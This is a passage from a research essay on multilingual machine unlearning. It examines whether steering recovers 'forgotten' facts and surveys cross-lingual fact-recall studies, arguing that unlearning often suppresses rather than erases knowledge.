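Xiang and colleagues chose the strength and location of the steering by testing on the forget set, the same questions they used to measure recovery, because they wanted to estimate the most that an attacker could extract. The 50 and 90 percent figures are therefore best-case results, and settings chosen using questions about other authors would probably recover less. The tuning also favoured the real vectors over the random ones. In Qwen, the random vectors used settings chosen for the real ones, and in Gemma they used one fixed strength, while the strength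 of the real vectors varied by language.

But tuning cannot explain the main result. The forget set contains 40 questions about two authors, with answers that include names, prizes and book titles. The vectors came from questions about other authors, and a few settings for strength and location cannot supply dozens of specific answers. Apart from correct guesses, the answers must have come from information still in the model's weights.

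Guessing probably explains a small part of the recovery. After unlearning, the model scored close to zero in English, whereas a model that had never learned the facts would guess some of them correctly. Steering that only made the model willing to answer would restore those correct guesses. Applying the same steering to a reference model would measure this effect, but the published results don't include that test. Qwen models that had learned the facts in another language scored between 8 and 16 on English questions, which gives a rough upper limit for guessing. This is well below the roughly 45 points gained by recovering half the lost score.

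The experiment is more useful as a test of unlearning than as a model of an attack. Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter the unlearned model's activations and knows what kind of material it unlearned. But their method also uses the model from before unlearning, and anyone with that model could ask it for the facts directly.

For these three methods, then, unlearning was largely suppression. Whatever steering did not recover may be gone, or may need a different intervention. The result shows that the signal blocking the answers is similar across languages. It does not show that the model stored each fact once, because the same signal could block answers drawn from separate copies.

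### Why targeted edits may differ

The late-layer changes that Xiang and colleagues found are consistent with the success of MUTE and UNLEARN, which target what the languages share. Ordinary unlearning penalises the final answer and lets training change any layer. Disrupting the last steps before an English answer may be the easiest way to satisfy that penalty. MUTE trains only one middle layer, so any change it makes has to affect all the later layers. UNLEARN subtracts directions from the weights, some of which matter in several languages.

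Both kinds of result fit the mixed hypothesis. But even if a model forgets a fact in many languages, the fact may not be erased, since MUTE leaves most of the model's layers unchanged.

Lizzo and Heck argue that models have an "interlingua", a shared set of directions that aligns meaning across languages. They point out that forgetting partly spreads to other languages, spreads further with joint unlearning, and crosses between scripts. All three would also occur if the languages shared a signal that blocks answers. Their experiment removing the shared directions is better evidence, because removing the parts specific to one language had a different effect.

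The same steering test would help show whether these methods erase facts or only suppress them. For MUTE, the steering vectors would come from unlearning another subject at the same layer. If reversing that change restored the chemistry answers in all seven languages, MUTE would have only suppressed the chemistry facts.

If steering failed to bring them back, the result would be harder to interpret. If RMU gave every forget question exactly the same activation vector, subtracting an average change would still leave the chemistry questions indistinguishable. Steering at that layer would then fail even though the other layers still stored everything they had about chemistry. A relearning test would be a useful second check.

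UNLEARN subtracts the matrix $T'$, which changes a layer's output by $-T'x$, where $x$ is the layer's input, so the change differs from question to question. Vectors averaged over other authors would undo only the part of the change that is common to all authors. If that restored the facts about Montenegro, UNLEARN would have removed a general path to such facts instead of the facts themselves.

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* reports no steering or relearning test for MUTE. Xiang and colleagues ran their own versions of these tests only on models unlearned with DPO, gradient ascent or NPO.

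### Shared concepts and shared recall

Studies of word translation give direct evidence that language models share concepts between languages. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt asking it to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another asking it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the activations at the last token from the first run into the second.

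When the experimenters copied from an early layer, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. Copying from layers 12 to 16 made it write "lemon" in Italian, and copying from later layers made it write "book" in Italian. The output language was therefore determined before the concept, and the experimenters could change the language without changing the concept.

That result still allows for a separate version of the concept "book" in each language. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" from prompts in five languages and copied the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If the five versions were incompatible, the average should have made the translation worse. Instead, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when the activations came from one language. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not help,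 so the improvement came from combining languages. The result held in five other models, including Llama 3, Aya 23 and an earlier version of Qwen.

The words in this test were simple, and Dumas and colleagues caution that more complex concepts might behave differently. A model that shares concepts across languages also may not share the facts that connect them. For example, it could represent Carmen Montenegro and historical fiction the same way in every language, yet learn the connection between them only in English.

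Fierro and colleagues tested such connections with well-known facts, such as the capitals of countries. In three multilingual models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, they copied activations at the last token from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. Suppose the English prompt asks for the capital of France and the Spanish prompt asks for the capital of the United Kingdom. With activations from the right layers, the model answers "London". It gets the country from the Spanish prompt and the instruction to name the capital in English from the English prompt.

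The instruction formed in English therefore works on a country the model read about in Spanish. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the last token first encodes the relation, such as "capital of", then the output language and finally the answer. Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent the subject and relation largely independently of language but extract the answer in a language-specific way, which is close to the mixed hypothesis. In mT5, which has a different architecture, the relation and the language arrive at about the same time, so the experiment could not separate them.

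These findings also suggest how unlearning could suppress a fact in one language. The model extracts the answer in its later layers, after it has determined the output language. Training that disrupts the extraction of English answers could leave the subject, the relation and the Spanish answer mostly unchanged.

The main limitation is that Fierro and colleagues analysed only facts that a model recalled correctly in the language being tested. EuroLLM gave 2,332 correct answers in English but only 308 in Korean. The experiment shows how successful recall works, but not whether EuroLLM failed on the other Korean questions because it never reached the fact or because it could not express it.

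### A detour through English

Lu and Eickhoff (2025) found in *Paths Not Taken* that models process questions in languages other than English with a fact-recall mechanism centred on English, then translate the answer back. Sometimes the question does not engage this mechanism strongly enough, and sometimes the model finds the English answer but translates it wrongly. Correcting both problems inside the model raised recall accuracy by more than 35 percent in the weakest language.

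If recall runs through English, unlearning in English should affect other languages more than the reverse. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* reports this asymmetry. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu also had Llama 3.1 unlearn the chemistry questions in a single language, using gradient ascent on all layers. English unlearning cut accuracy from 86 to 28 percent in English, and from 64–80 percent to 43–55 percent in the other six languages. Hindi unlearning cut accuracy from 64 to 2 percent in Hindi but changed every other language's score by less than one point.

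Stronger forgetting in English cannot explain the difference, because the Hindi run removed more in Hindi than the English run did in English. An English-centred mechanism can explain it, since training on English would disrupt a path that many languages use, while training on Hindi would break only the path for Hindi. However, the result needs repeating, because Hindi unlearning also left the history and law scores in all six other languages exactly unchanged, which is surprising for training that could change every layer.

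*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, in each of eight languages, a model recalled facts better when they appeared more often in the training data. For Russian, recall was nearly perfect above 1,000 occurrences. The number of occurrences in Russian should matter less if a model can retrieve every stored fact equally well in any language. However, this pattern does not rule out a shared store, because facts that are common in Russian text are often common in English text too. Repetition in Russian may also help the model retrieve the stored fact or write the answer.

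Some knowledge should differ between languages. Someone who asks for the emergency telephone number in Hindi probably needs a different answer from someone who asks in French. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found that training which brings a model's languages closer together improves the transfer of general knowledge but makes answers less specific to each culture. Steering at selected layers restored some of the lost detail, so the training had suppressed part of it, but other details appeared to be permanently lost. A model that stored every fact once for all languages would have trouble keeping such distinctions.

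### Facts from brief fine-tuning

Most of the evidence for shared recall comes from well-known facts, which a model sees in many wordings and languages during pretraining. Xiang and colleagues instead trained their models on facts about invented authors, making six passes over the TOFU questions with one wording of each fact in each learning language. A model can do well on such questions by learning which answer follows which question, without connecting the fact to much else it knows. That would help explain why the facts spread so poorly to other languages.

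Knowledge from pretraining can cross languages more easily. GPT-4o can name the author and title of a book from 66 percent of excerpts translated into languages such as Yoruba, Sesotho and Tahitian, and the translations are new, so it cannot have memorised them. Removing the characters' names lowers its accuracy only modestly, but it can fill in a missing character's name only 6 percent of the time. Recognising a famous book takes much less specific knowledge than remembering who appears in a given passage, and such details are closer to what a deletion request concerns.

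Sharing facts better across languages would not necessarily make pretrained facts easier to unlearn. A fact that appeared in many languages during pretraining may have one shared representation and many paths leading to it. Unlearning in English might block only the English path, as happened with invented facts that models had learned in six languages. A model may even store one fact both in a shared form and in a form tied to the original text, as Lu and Koehn inferred from their false-news experiment.

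Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to facts from pretraining, and they cite recent work suggesting that such facts respond differently to unlearning than briefly learned ones. Their steering result is therefore good evidence of suppression for briefly learned facts, but it does not show how much of a fact set from pretraining, such as a famous novelist's biography, would remain after the same unlearning.

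The patching experiment could help connect the two kinds of evidence. Fierro and colleagues applied it only to facts from pretraining. A researcher could teach a model about the author Montenegro in English, then copy the instruction "name the genre, in English" from a question about another author into a Hindi question about her. If the model answered "historical fiction", it would be recalling a briefly learned fact in much the same way as it recalls a country's capital. Repeating the test after unlearning in English would show whether the model could still recall the fact this way. With more compute, a researcher could mix invented facts into a small model's pretraining data, some in one language and some in several, and then unlearn both groups in English alone.
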